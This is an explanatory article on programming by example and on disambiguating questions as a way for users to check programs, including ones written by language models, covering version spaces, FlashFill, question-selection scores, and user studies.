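# Programming by example as a way to check AI-written code: how users choose between candidate programs, and how far the method scales

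## Why a few examples leave the program undecided

Programming by example lets people get a computer program without writing one. The user supplies a few sample inputs, each paired with the output they want, and software searches for a program that turns each of those inputs into its output. The method suits small, repetitive jobs on text and tables, such as reformatting a column of names or pulling the dates out of a log file. Many people with such jobs are non-programmers, which here means that they cannot judge a program by reading its code, but giving examples comes naturally to them. Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, studied Excel help forums and found that people who wanted a small program mostly described it to the forums' experts by giving inputs and outputs.

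Examples are easy to give, but they settle less than they seem to. Suppose a user has a column of names and types "A. Lovelace" beside "Ada Lovelace". At least five rules would produce that:

| Rule | Ada Lovelace | Grace Hopper | Mary Ann Evans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial of the first word, then the last word | A. Lovelace | G. Hopper | M. Evans |
| Initial of the first word, then everything after the first space | A. Lovelace | G. Hopper | M. Ann Evans |
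| Initial of every word but the last, then the last word | A. Lovelace | G. Hopper | M. A. Evans |
| Initial of the next-to-last word, then the last word | A. Lovelace | G. Hopper | A. Evans |
| The fixed letter "A", then the last word | A. Lovelace | A. Hopper | A. Evans |

All five programs fit the example, but on "Mary Ann Evans" they give four different outputs. That name is a distinguishing input, meaning one on which at least two fitting programs give different outputs. Which example the user gives can matter more than how many. Adding "Grace Hopper" as a second example rules out only the program that uses the fixed letter "A", and a hundred more two-word names would rule out none of the other four.

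Real cases are similarly ambiguous. In *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge*, Gantenbein reports an example from Gulwani in which "Rick Rashid" should become "Rashid, R.", and the R may come from either name. A wrong rule can also be unreasonable. *Neural-Guided Deductive Search for Real-Time Program Synthesis from Examples* (2018) describes two programs that fit the same example, but one shortens "Yoshua Bengio" to "Y Bengio" and the other shortens it to "s Bengio".

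### Restricted languages, version spaces and ranking

In a general-purpose programming language, infinitely many programs fit any example. Builders of these systems therefore search a domain-specific language, a small language made for one kind of job. *Programming by Examples* (Gulwani and Jain, 2017) gives a toy language for text, with operations to write a fixed string, copy the part of the input between two positions, and join pieces together. A position is either a character count or a description of the surrounding characters, such as "the last place with a space on its left and a letter on its right". In this language, the first rule in the table is to copy the first character, add a full stop and a space, and then add everything after the last space.

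The language that Gulwani designed for spreadsheets also has loops and if-then conditions, but it leaves out either-or patterns and most forms of repetition inside patterns because they would make the search slow. As a result, the language could not do some jobs, such as turning a date into a day of the week, no matter how many examples the user gave.

The set of all programs in the language that fit the examples is the version space. For a language L and examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), it is

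V = { P in L : P(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n }.

The term comes from machine learning, where Mitchell used it for rules that sort things into two classes. Tessa Lau extended it to programs that turn one object into another in her dissertation, *Programming by demonstration*. Each new example can only shrink V, but V starts enormous. In *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, Mayer, Soares and colleagues mention sizes such as 10³⁰. Software can handle sets this large only because the programs share most of their parts.

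The user needs only one of these programs, so the software usually ranks them and runs the one with the highest score. Simple rankers give higher scores to short programs with few fixed strings. Others score programs by what they would produce. Gulwani and Jain use the input "Missing page numbers, 1993" with the output "1993", which fits both "extract the first number" and "extract the last number". The form of the two programs gives no reason to favour either. But on the next row, "64-67, 1995", the first program returns 64 and the second returns 1995. The second seems more likely to be what a person would want, because it produces a column of plausible years.

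Ranking the candidate programs usually puts a correct one first, but it is less reliable with only one example. Gulwani and Jain trained a ranker on about 75 tasks from real customers and tested it on 300 others, counting a program as correct if it gave the right output on the task's remaining inputs. The top-ranked program was correct on 69.2% of tasks with one example, 91.4% with two, and 98.6% with four. With one example, choosing the shortest program succeeded on only 2.4% of tasks, compared with 14.2% for a random choice, probably because the shortest program often just repeats the sample output whatever the input. A user who gave one example and trusted the top-ranked program would have had a wrong program on about three tasks in ten, and could not have told from the scores which ones.

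### FlashFill and errors that nobody notices

Microsoft brought the method to a mass market with FlashFill, a feature of Excel 2013. The user types a result or two in an empty column and Excel proposes the rest. Reviewers were delighted, and Gantenbein quotes one who called it "Genius", but John Walkenbach, who wrote well-known Excel textbooks, was worried. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (Le, Raza and colleagues, 2017) quotes his warning that FlashFill could lead to "lots of bad data", since many users would look at a few filled cells and assume that it had worked. Mayer and colleagues quote him adding that most of the data would be fine, but that there might be exceptions that only a very careful check would find.

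In a list of two thousand names, thirty might have three words, and none of those might appear on the first screen. Le and colleagues note that FlashFill suits people who can look over a few rows and correct mistakes, which becomes tedious or impossible on a large sheet. In Microsoft's training for Excel 2013, FlashFill leaves a visible gap for names without a middle name until the user types one more example. But when every row is filled, nothing marks a wrong result such as "M. Ann Evans" in row 800.

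Gulwani's 2011 prototype ran every program that fit the user's examples on every row. It filled each cell from the top-ranked program and highlighted any cell for which the programs gave more than one output, which showed the user the distinguishing inputs in their own data. *More on Formula by Example* (Solodkin, 2023) introduced FlashFill's successor, Formula by Example, which instead produces a formula that the user can read and edit. It still ranks the formulas and offers the most likely one. If that formula is wrong, the user has to notice and add an example, and seeing the formula helps little if they cannot read it.

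Lau (2008) described part of the problem before FlashFill existed, in *Why PBD Systems Fail*, an essay that *AI Magazine* published in 2009. The essay looked back on three systems for programming by demonstration, a close relative of programming by example in which the software learns by watching the user carry out the task. None of the technology in the field had been widely adopted, and Lau named usability as a critical barrier. Much of the evidence concerned trust. System administrators feared that a procedure they had taught the software might wipe a client's hard disk, and 99% accuracy did not reassure them if the other 1% could be destructive. With another of the systems, a script could go wrong halfway through and still report success, and few users watched closely enough to notice. Mayer and colleagues summarize Lau's diagnosis as a lack of usability and of confidence.

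FlashFill largely dealt with the first of these, since typing one example is about as little as a user can do. Confidence is harder to get right. Lau's administrators trusted the program too little and the users Walkenbach worried about trusted it too much, but neither group had a good way to check whether it was right.

### Asking instead of guessing

The help forums already had a slow remedy. In a thread that Gulwani retells, a user wanted to extract a number like 865-000-0000 from long lines of text. The expert first sent a program that took the twelve characters after the first "]". The user reported back that one line had no bracket. The second program found the first hyphen and took three characters to its left and eight to its right, but it failed on a line containing the name "GEDA-MARY". The third program worked by looking for groups of three, three and four characters separated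 by hyphens.

Such exchanges could take days, and the user had to do the hard part, finding the line that broke the program. Ordinary programming by example leaves the same work to the user. Software is better suited to it because it can run the competing programs and find where they differ. Mayer and colleagues credit the idea to Jha and colleagues, whose system produced two programs that both fit the examples, and an input for which they gave different outputs. The full procedure has six steps, which the names can illustrate.

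1. Generate candidates. A candidate program is one that is still consistent with everything the user has said so far. After "Ada Lovelace" there are (at least) the five in the table.
2. Find a distinguishing input. "Grace Hopper" would set only one candidate apart from the rest. "Mary Ann Evans" splits the five into four groups, so it makes the better question.
3. Ask the user which output is right for "Mary Ann Evans", ideally leaving room to answer "none of these".
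4. Update. If the user gives output y for input x, the software keeps the candidates with P(x) = y and drops the others. "M. Evans" leaves one of the five. "A. Evans" leaves two, and now "Grace Hopper" is worth asking about.
5. Stop when no available input separates the remaining candidates, or when another question would cost the user more than it is worth.
6. Accept the program that is left, or reject it.

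Disambiguation repeats steps two to four, asking the user questions to narrow the candidates to the program they mean. Le and colleagues model this process formally, with one component that learns programs and another, the "hypothesizer", that looks for the most useful question. In their model, the process converges if the top-ranked program at the end does everything the user's full task requires, and it fails if no candidates remain. The software can detect only failure; the user has to judge convergence because only they know the full task.

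How far the candidates must be narrowed depends on what the program is for. Gulwani argued that a spreadsheet tool need not narrow them to a single program. The expert's third program accepted any characters between the hyphens. A version that accepted only digits would have filled in the same cells, and one that required the prefix 865 might have too. Programs that give the same outputs on every input tried are observationally equivalent, which is enough for a list that the user will process once.

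A program that will run again on new data must do more than produce the right output on the current data. A colleague of Gulwani's, Ben Zorn, wanted to count visits to web pages in a "pictures" folder and gave the prototype a few examples from a weekly report. The resulting column was correct, but the program never looked for the word "pictures". It counted slashes, because in that week's report the picture pages, and only those, had six slashes in their addresses. No question about that week's rows could have exposed the mistake, since the program handled all of them correctly. A later count would have been wrong if a page outside the folder also had six slashes in its address.

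### When a language model writes the candidates

Many people now get code by describing what they want to a language model, but descriptions are ambiguous too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a program could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. A language model will typically write the first program, so someone who meant the second gets code that runs and looks right, much as FlashFill's users got a full column.

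TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped build, uses the same loop. It has a language model write several programs for one request, looks for tests on which they disagree, and asks the user whether each test shows the right behaviour. The answers rule out candidates and are also kept as a specification, a precise, checkable statement of what the program should do, even if only for a handful of inputs.

The first step, generating candidate programs, is less reliable with a language model. A complete search of a small language finds the right program whenever the language contains one, but a language model supplies only a sample of programs, which may all misread the request in the same way. If every program keeps a single copy of each number, no input will make their outputs differ, and the user won't learn that the request had a second meaning. The code can also do far more than fill a column. Lahiri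 points out that real software has side effects and changing internal state, which are hard to describe with a list of inputs and outputs.

People may still want the loop, because the older check, reading the code, is disappearing. Lahiri describes the human shifting from writing code to supervising it, and in "vibe coding", where people accept code with little or no review, to passively consuming it. Non-programmers could never check code by reading it. But anyone who knows what they want from the list can say whether it should come out as [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4], and Lahiri stresses that only the user can settle that.

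Oversight is a procedure by which people find out whether an AI system's work is what they wanted, and reject it if not. The loop is designed for selection, which means picking the best of the candidates. Oversight also needs acceptance, the judgement that the picked program is good enough to use. Even for a column of names, the best candidate may not be good enough. Gulwani's test data include "Ken McMillan, II", which the user of the earlier example would presumably want as "K. McMillan". The five rules turn it into "K. II", "K. McMillan, II", "K. M. II", "M. II" and "A. II". A user who was asked only about Mary Ann Evans would have selected the rule that produces "K. II". That rule is the best of the five given that answer, but the user should reject it if the column includes Ken McMillan.

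## Generating candidates and finding an input that separates them

None of the five rules turns "Ken McMillan, II" into "K. McMillan", so no question about them could have led the user to a program that handles that name. Questions can only help the user choose among candidates that the software has already produced. The candidate ceiling is the share of tasks for which those candidates include a correct program, and accuracy cannot exceed it, however the questions are asked. With a ceiling of 80%, a user who answers every question perfectly still gets no correct program on one task in five.

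How high the ceiling is depends on whether the candidates come from a version space or from a language model.

### How a version space stores 10³⁰ programs

No computer can list 10³⁰ programs one by one. Mayer and colleagues explain the way around this with an operation that copies part of a text, SubStr(s, p₁, p₂), where s is the text, p₁ is the position where the copy starts and p₂ is the position where it ends. Suppose the user wants "Lovelace" from "Ada Lovelace". Several descriptions fit each position:

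| Where the copy can start | Where it can end |
|---|---|
| After the first space | At the end of the text |
| After the last space | After the last letter |
| Before the last capital letter | After the second word |
| After the fourth character | After the twelfth character |
| Eight characters before the end | |

Any start can go with any end, so these nine descriptions stand for 5 × 4 = 20 programs. The software stores the two lists and a tag showing that every combination is valid.

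In the formal definition that Le and colleagues give, a version space is an explicit list of programs, a union of smaller version spaces, or a join, which applies an operation to every combination of programs from smaller version spaces. Unions cover cases such as the "A" in "A. Lovelace", which a program could copy from the name or write as a fixed letter. If the parts of a union do not overlap, their sizes add up. In a join they multiply:

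size of a union = |N₁| + |N₂| + ... + |Nₖ|

size of a join = |N₁| × |N₂| × ... × |Nₖ|

Fifteen positions with 100 descriptions each would give 100¹⁵ = 10³⁰ programs, but the software would store only 1,500 descriptions. Le and colleagues mention version spaces of up to 10⁵⁰ programs.

Each answer from the user shortens the lists directly. If the user says "Mary Ann Evans" should give "Evans", two of the starts remain ("after the last space" and "before the last capital letter"), and so do two of the ends ("at the end of the text" and "after the last letter"). That leaves four of the original twenty programs. Le and colleagues treat the remaining structure as a new, smaller language and search only that in the next round, so the software doesn't have to start again with a longer list of examples.

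Designers can enlarge the language so that a version space can include more programs, but the search then takes longer and leaves more candidates to tell apart.

The software still has to compare a sample of programs, since it cannot run 10³⁰ of them. For FlashFill's language, Le and colleagues draw 2,000 programs and group them by output. They found that a sample of this size would probably include at least one program from every large group. *Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2020) presents a sampler that draws programs from a version space according to a probability model. Either sample may miss a small group, but that group's programs remain in the version space and can be drawn in a later round.

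### Sampling programs from a language model

A language model offers no such second chance. Suppose that a request has an unusual reading, and that the model writes a program for that reading 2% of the time. If the samples are independent, the probability that at least one of n samples follows the unusual reading is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ.

If each sample independently has a 2% chance of following a particular reading of the task, the probability that at least one of 20 samples follows it is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A user who had that reading in mind would be unable to choose it about two times out of three. The probability rises to 64% with 50 samples, and reaching 95% takes 149.

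*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that samples far more than that. The system, APEL, lets non-programmers choose between queries in SQL, the standard database query language. For each request, it drew 4,000 queries from Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, using 200 prompts with 20 samples each. It discarded the queries that failed to run, ran the others on 1,000 random databases, and merged those that returned the same results on every one. Queries that look different can do the same job, and a user gains nothing by choosing between them. APEL kept the 16 largest groups, which included a correct query for 94% of requests. Each group's share of the samples became its prior, the probability that it is right before the user has answered anything.

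Merging can also hide a real difference. If two queries disagree on one random database in a thousand, there is about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that they agree on all 1,000 databases tested. APEL would then treat them as one candidate, and the user would never see the difference. The merged queries are only observationally equivalent, meaning that they agree on the inputs tested. *Neural Program Synthesis with Query* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines the stronger property of functional equivalence, which requires the same output on every valid input. No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs have this property, so the paper's experiments checked each program on 100 examples instead.

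More samples help only if they differ. He, Wang and colleagues (*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, 2026) tried to get more variety by rewording the prompt in 18 ways, such as making it more formal or adding a remark about the weather. When they repeated the experiment, sampling the original prompt 18 times led to slightly better final programs, by 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points.

In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) sampled 50 programs per problem from Google's Gemini models. On average, each problem's programs fell into only 1.2 to 1.5 groups with different behaviour, and the largest group held 38 to 48 of the 50. The problems were short exercises with fairly clear descriptions, so some of this agreement is a good sign, but it also means that 50 programs may reflect only one or two interpretations of a request.

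### An input on which two programs differ

Once there are candidates, the software needs an input that separates them. Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, used an SMT solver, a tool that either finds values that satisfy a logical formula or proves that there are none. The solver's task is to find two programs P₁ and P₂ and an input x such that

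P₁(xᵢ) = P₂(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every example i, and P₁(x) ≠ P₂(x).

An oracle, meaning any source of correct outputs, then supplies the output for x, which rules out at least one of the two programs. If the solver proves that no such pair of programs and input exists, all remaining programs give the same output on every input the formula covers.

Jha and colleagues applied the method to programs that manipulate bits and to malware deliberately made hard to read. A solver is valuable for such code because two programs might differ on only one of about four billion 32-bit numbers. Random tests would almost certainly miss that number, but a solver can work it out from the code. But the method handled only programs without loops, and Mayer and colleagues contrast it with their own, which is fast enough for a user to wait for. Asking about an input that separates two programs may also rule out only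 one of them, so narrowing down thousands of candidates this way could take thousands of questions.

Mayer and colleagues' tool, FlashProg, compares candidate programs on the document that the user wants to process. It replaces parts of the top-ranked program with their ten highest-ranked alternatives and runs these variants on the document. At the first place where a variant's result differs from the original's, it asks the user what to extract. In the researchers' user study and most of their benchmarks, five questions were enough for any one field, although the number could in theory grow exponentially. The user already knows the data in the document, and any difference found there affects the user's task. But the document may contain nothing that exposes a wrong rule. For example, only an invented address would have exposed the program that counted slashes in web addresses.

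### Which input makes the best question

Usually many inputs separate the candidates, and some do it much better than others. In *At the End of Synthesis*, Shriver, Elbaum and Stolee group the candidates by the output they produce on each input, then choose the input that produces the most groups. If two inputs tie, they choose the one whose groups vary least in size.

In one case, a user wants to join a table of San Francisco restaurants to a table of inspection scores and drop the rows with invalid coordinates. Programming-by-example software found 4,418 programs that fit one example, but only two of them were correct. The first input it chose split the programs into 16 groups. The right answer, an empty table, left 1,324 candidates. The next two answers left 36 and then 2, and those two behaved identically.

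A simpler way to measure how evenly a question splits the programs is to divide the size of the smallest group by the size of the largest, with a score of zero if there is only one group. This works well for questions with two possible answers, where a 50–50 split scores 1 and a 99–1 split scores about 0.01. With more answers it can mislead, because groups of 34, 33, 32 and 1 score only 0.03 even though any answer would rule out at least 66 of the 100 programs.

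Group sizes also ignore how likely each program is. Suppose that each candidate s has probability p(s). The probability that the right answer for input x is y is then

q(y) = the sum of p(s) over all candidates with s(x) = y.

The worst-case rule chooses the input whose largest q(y) is smallest, so that even the least helpful answer leaves candidate programs with as little total probability as possible. SampleSy, one of Ji and colleagues' algorithms, approximates this rule by applying it to a sample of programs.

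Le and colleagues use a different worst-case score. For each possible answer, they find the highest-ranked program that would survive it, and the question's score is the lowest of those ranks:

score = the minimum over answers r of the maximum of h(P) over the programs P that survive r,

where h is the ranking function. A high score means that every answer on offer is one that a plausible program would give. If no question scores above a set threshold, the software stops asking and accepts the top-ranked program.

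Information gain uses all the probabilities. It starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

H(p) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s).

One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The expected information gain of input x is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

IG(x) = H(p) − Σ q(y) H(p after answer y).

Working this out directly would mean updating the probabilities for every possible answer. Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, show that there is no need to. Once the program is known, its output on x is known too, so the uncertainty about the program and the answer together is just the uncertainty about the program. But that joint uncertainty is also the uncertainty about the answer, H(q), plus the uncertainty about the program that remains after the answer. Subtracting gives

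IG(x) = H(q).

If the user always answers correctly, the most informative input is the one whose output the software is least able to predict. Zhong and colleagues use the general formula and allow for wrong answers, which makes each answer less informative.

### The four ways to remove duplicates

The request to remove duplicates from a list shows how the scores compare. Say that a language model has produced four candidates, with priors in brackets:

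| Input | Keep first occurrence (0.5) | Drop every repeated value (0.2) | Keep last occurrence (0.1) | Sorted unique values (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] |
| [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [1, 3, 4] | [1, 3, 2, 4] | [1, 2, 3, 4] |
| [2, 1, 1] | [2, 1] | [2] | [2, 1] | [1, 2] |
| [3, 1, 3, 2] | [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2] | [1, 3, 2] | [1, 2, 3] |

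The scores are:

| Input | Smallest group ÷ largest group | Probability left in the worst case | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | 0 | 1.0 | 0 bits |
| [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.16 bits |
| [2, 1, 1] | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.37 bits |
| [3, 1, 3, 2] | 1 | 0.5 | 1.76 bits |

All four programs return [1, 2, 3] unchanged, so asking about it would waste the user's time. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], two of the programs return [1, 2, 3, 4], and together they have probability 0.7. The other two outputs have probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. The information gain is

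−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.36 + 0.46 + 0.33 ≈ 1.16 bits.

The longer calculation gives the same result. The four priors have an entropy of 1.76 bits. If the user answers [1, 2, 3, 4], which has probability 0.7, the two surviving programs have probabilities 0.71 and 0.29, and 0.86 bits of uncertainty remain. Any other answer leaves no uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.7 × 0.86 ≈ 0.60 bits, so the answer removes 1.76 − 0.60 = 1.16 bits on average.

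Each program gives a different output for the list [3, 1, 3, 2], so one correct answer from the user leaves only one candidate and provides the full 1.76 bits of information. With [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the user would have to answer a second question seven times in ten.

The even-split score rates [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] and [2, 1, 1] equally, because it counts programs without weighting them. The score of Le and colleagues, with the priors used in place of ranks, is higher for [2, 1, 1] (0.2) than for [3, 1, 3, 2] (0.1). This is because one possible answer to [3, 1, 3, 2] would leave only the least likely program, "keep last occurrence". That score penalizes inputs with a far-fetched possible answer, while information gain rewards inputs that split the candidates as finely as possible.

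### Choosing one question at a time

The best single question may not be the best one to start a series with. Tiwari and colleagues prove that finding the plan that needs the fewest questions in the worst case is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also solve a large family of hard problems quickly. Their proof starts from one of these problems, set cover, in which the task is to pick the fewest sets that together contain every item. Choosing questions is similar because each answer rules out a set of wrong programs, and the user wants the fewest answers that together rule out all of them.

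Tiwari and colleagues therefore use a greedy rule, which always asks the question with the highest information gain, without planning later questions. They prove that if the available questions can identify the program, the greedy rule will identify it, though perhaps not in the fewest questions. In one simple case, no other rule does better. If the user has a number in mind and the software must find its place in a sorted list, with every place equally likely, the greedy rule becomes binary search, which halves the list with each question.

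The greedy rule can sometimes ask more questions than necessary. Suppose six equally likely programs are laid out in two rows of three. Input X reveals the column (1.58 bits) and input Y reveals the row (1 bit), so together they always identify the program. A third input, Z, identifies three of the programs individually but leaves the other three in one group, which forms an L shape in the layout (two in one row and the third directly above or below one of them). The greedy rule asks about Z first because it has the highest gain, 1.79 bits. Half the time, Z alone identifies the program. Otherwise, the user may still have to answer both X and Y, making three questions instead of two. The greedy rule averages only 1.83 questions, so it is worse only if the user cares more about the worst case than the average.

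Huang and colleagues tried to avoid this short-sightedness by training a neural network to account for the whole series of questions when choosing inputs. They tested it on Karel, a simple language for moving a robot around a grid. In one comparison, a program synthesizer trained on the network's inputs produced a correct program 48.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for carefully designed inputs and 32.3% for random ones.

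Tiwari and colleagues tested the greedy rule on 791 text tasks with a simulated user who always answered correctly. In the baseline, this user looked through the results and corrected the first wrong row, as a FlashFill user would. The researchers compared this baseline with software that chose its questions from nearly all the rows, and with software that grouped the rows by the form of the output and then considered only a few from each group.

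| Method | Questions about rows that were already right | Errors left for the user to find | Tasks finished within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User corrects the first wrong row | 0 | 4,840 | 109 |
| Questions from nearly all rows | 5,082 | 3 | 110 |
| Questions from rows grouped by output | 276 | 193 | 690 |

Grouping spared the user a great many questions about differences that hardly mattered, but it also left 190 more errors for the user to find without help. Tiwari and colleagues consider a missed error worse than a needless question, because the question takes only a quick confirmation, while the error may lead the user to stop early and keep a wrong program.

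Grouping rows by the form of the input can also identify rows the user may need to check even when the candidates agree. If the user's example turns "12 in" into "12", nearly all candidates will turn "30 cm" into "30". The row's information gain is then close to zero, but the user may well want a different output for centimetres. Tiwari and colleagues argue that the software should show this row anyway because it looks different.

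### Large random inputs and small questions

When the user's data contains no good input to ask about, the software has to generate one. Testers have long used fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of random inputs. Large random inputs separate candidates well because they give the programs many chances to differ. But their size also makes them bad questions, because the user has to work through the whole input to find the right output.

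Zhong and colleagues deal with this by fuzzing first and shrinking afterwards:

1. Generate many large random databases and keep the one with the highest information gain.
2. Remove 5% of its records at random. If the gain falls, try again with a different 5%, up to 20 times, and keep the best attempt.
3. Repeat the removals, and out of all the databases with at most 30 records, choose the one with the highest gain.
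4. Run the whole search three times, keep the best result, and delete any tables and columns that none of the candidate queries mentions.

The same idea works on lists. Suppose fuzzing produces [5, 8, 2, 5, 9, 1, 2]. This list separates all four ways of removing duplicates, for an information gain of 1.76 bits, but the user has to keep track of seven numbers. Dropping the 8, the 9 and the last 2 leaves [5, 2, 5, 1], which still separates all four. Dropping the 1 as well leaves [5, 2, 5], but then "keep last occurrence" and "sorted unique values" both return [2, 5], and the gain falls to 1.49 bits. No list of three numbers separates all four programs, so shrinking should stop at four numbers.

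A small input can reveal an error that is hard to see in the code. Zhong and colleagues give the request "Find the first name of students who have both cat and dog pets". One candidate query lists the first names of dog owners and of cat owners, then returns the names in both lists. This query is wrong, though it looks right even to many programmers. In a tiny database where Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat, it returns "Alice", although no student has both pets. In a database with thousands of students, the extra name would be easy to miss.

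The questions that APEL generated for a request contained 10 records in total, on average, while the sample databases that came with the test set averaged 33,295. Shrinking the databases loses some information. With a simulated user who never made mistakes, one question about a small database led to the right query 81% of the time, compared with 86% for one question about the full sample database, which a real user could not have answered. With up to three questions about small databases, the rate rose to 91%.

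Random data can also be confusing for reasons other than its size. Zhong and colleagues found that their method could produce unnatural databases, or ones on which the queries returned nothing, and they had to add fixes. Shriver and colleagues limited their tables to four rows and filled them by shuffling values from the user's example, because they expected familiar values to make the output easier to work out. They also assumed that giving the output for a ready-made input is easier than thinking up a useful input, but they had not yet tested this on people.

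### Settling disagreements without a user

In 2026, several research groups built systems that look for such inputs to choose between programs written by a language model. These systems are designed to return one program per problem, usually on a benchmark. They choose it based on how the candidates behave, without asking a person which output is right.

Jiang and colleagues have the language model write the inputs. It first lists ten kinds of input, such as an empty list or a sorted list with duplicates, and then writes five of each. The system runs all 50 candidates on all 50 inputs and groups the candidates that behaved identically. It sets aside groups that crashed on any input, if it can, and returns the shortest program from the largest remaining group. The choice of inputs affected accuracy more than the voting rule did. Replacing these inputs with random ones, or with the few examples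 in the problem description, lowered accuracy by up to 11.3 percentage points, while accuracy under three voting rules differed by at most 1.4 points on the same inputs. This fits the remove-duplicates example, in which random lists drawn from a wide range of numbers would rarely contain a duplicate.

He and colleagues get their inputs from coverage-guided fuzzing, which repeatedly changes an input and saves the versions that reach new parts of the code. The system fuzzes one candidate for a minute and runs all 18 on the saved inputs. It sorts the candidates into two clusters and returns the most typical program in the larger one. Compared with taking a single answer from the same model, this raised accuracy by 0.5 to 13.5 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Fuzzing only one candidate saves computation, but it could miss a special case that only another candidate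 handles.

In *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) return to a method closer to the solver-based one of 2010. They use symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of particular values, to work out which conditions lead to which results. They then group programs that behave alike on all inputs within set bounds and choose one from the largest group.

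The system in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) generates tests, each with an input and an expected output. It writes several tests for every candidate, pools them, and selects the candidate that passes the most.

*BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) comes closest to producing a question that a user could answer. When two programs behave alike on every test so far, a language model writes a script that generates new inputs intended to make their outputs differ. If the outputs do differ, BACE saves the input as two rival tests, one with each program's output. At most one of the tests can be right, and a user who knew what the program was for could often say which.

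BACE instead estimates the probability that each program and each generated test is correct, starting at 0.2. A program's probability rises when it passes tests with high probabilities, and a test's probability rises when programs with high probabilities pass it. To keep wrong programs and wrong tests from raising each other's probabilities, BACE treats the one to three examples in the problem description as certainly correct. On 80 LiveCodeBench problems, it solved 72.5% with the model GPT-OSS-120b, compared with 57.5% when the model answered directly.

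These methods work well on benchmarks partly because each problem has one official meaning, which models usually get right. Agreement among samples is weaker evidence when a request has several reasonable meanings, and Cho and colleagues note that models can also make the same mistake repeatedly. For the request to remove duplicates, a majority vote would return "keep first occurrence" every time. If the priors matched what people want, half of users would get the wrong program even though the one they wanted was among the candidates.

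The vote tends to be more divided when the system chooses wrongly. Across all their experiments, Jiang and colleagues counted 119 cases in which a correct program was available but the system chose a wrong one. On those problems, the largest group held about 26 of the 50 candidates on average, compared with 38 to 48 on a typical problem. A divided vote is therefore a sign that the choice is unsafe to automate, and the software could ask the user about the input that divided the candidates.

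## Putting the question so that people answer it correctly

The input [3, 1, 3, 2] separates all four ways of removing duplicates, but that helps only if the user says correctly what should come out. A wrong answer is usually worse than no answer, because it removes the program the user wanted and later answers cannot bring it back. How often people make such mistakes depends partly on the form of the question. A doubt about duplicates could reach the user in at least five forms:

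| Form | Example | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an output | Should [3, 1, 3, 2] become [3, 1, 2], [1, 3, 2], [1, 2] or [1, 2, 3]? | Recognize the right result |
| Approve an output | Should [3, 1, 3, 2] become [3, 1, 2]? | Judge one proposed result |
| Supply an output | What should [3, 1, 3, 2] become? | Work out the result |
| Choose a rule | If a number occurs more than once, should the program keep one copy or none? | Think about a whole class of inputs |
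| Comment on the program | Which parts of this program are right? | Understand how the program works |

### Choosing an output or browsing the programs

FlashProg, a tool that Mayer and colleagues built for extracting data from documents, can settle an ambiguity by asking the user a question. In one example, a user wants to extract every author in a bibliography and highlights two names. The candidate programs differ on what else to extract, so FlashProg asks whether it should highlight "D. Richards", "C. D. Richards" or nothing. Picking a name gives FlashProg another example, while picking "nothing" rules out both names. After two rounds of questions, FlashProg extracts every author correctly.

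The user can also browse the programs. FlashProg describes the top-ranked program in English, using templates that turn code into phrases. A program that copies everything from the first to the last character of the second line, for instance, appears as "extract the second line". The user can click part of the description to see up to five alternatives and preview what each would extract.

Raw code had already put off expert users of a related Microsoft tool. They had complained that they could not see how the tool worked, but when Microsoft added an option to display the program, one of them replied, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am." A description in English can also be hard to judge. In the example, the right rule for extracting the list of authors from each publication is to take everything between the first space and the first full stop after a capitalized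 word. Mayer and colleagues admit that even a programmer would not easily think of this rule.

The researchers tested both methods on 29 people, all but one of whom had some programming experience. Each participant extracted data from three files: a list of bank addresses, a page of Amazon search results and a log of biology experiments. For one file they could only highlight examples, for another they also had the questions, and for the third they also had the program descriptions. The researchers had picked 31 values in these files that were easy to get wrong, and counted how many each person missed.

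People made fewer errors with the questions (p = 0.01) and with the program descriptions (p = 0.06) than with highlighting alone. A p-value of 0.01 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in a hundred. Mayer and colleagues count both results as significant, although 0.06 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Neither method made people significantly slower, and the two methods did not differ significantly from each other.

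Participants preferred the questions. When the questions were available, 93% of participants used them, compared with 45% for the descriptions. Nine of the 13 people who looked at the descriptions did not report trying any of the alternatives. Mayer and colleagues suspect that the descriptions may have reduced errors only because people spent longer looking at the screen. They think people liked the questions because the software took the initiative. A user who browses programs must first notice that something is wrong, which FlashFill's users often failed to do.

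After answering questions, people were somewhat more confident in the data they had extracted (p = 0.07), but they did not trust the program significantly more to work on other files. They were right to be cautious, because every question had come from the file they were working on. The researchers had chosen these tasks partly because people would want to reuse such programs on similar files.

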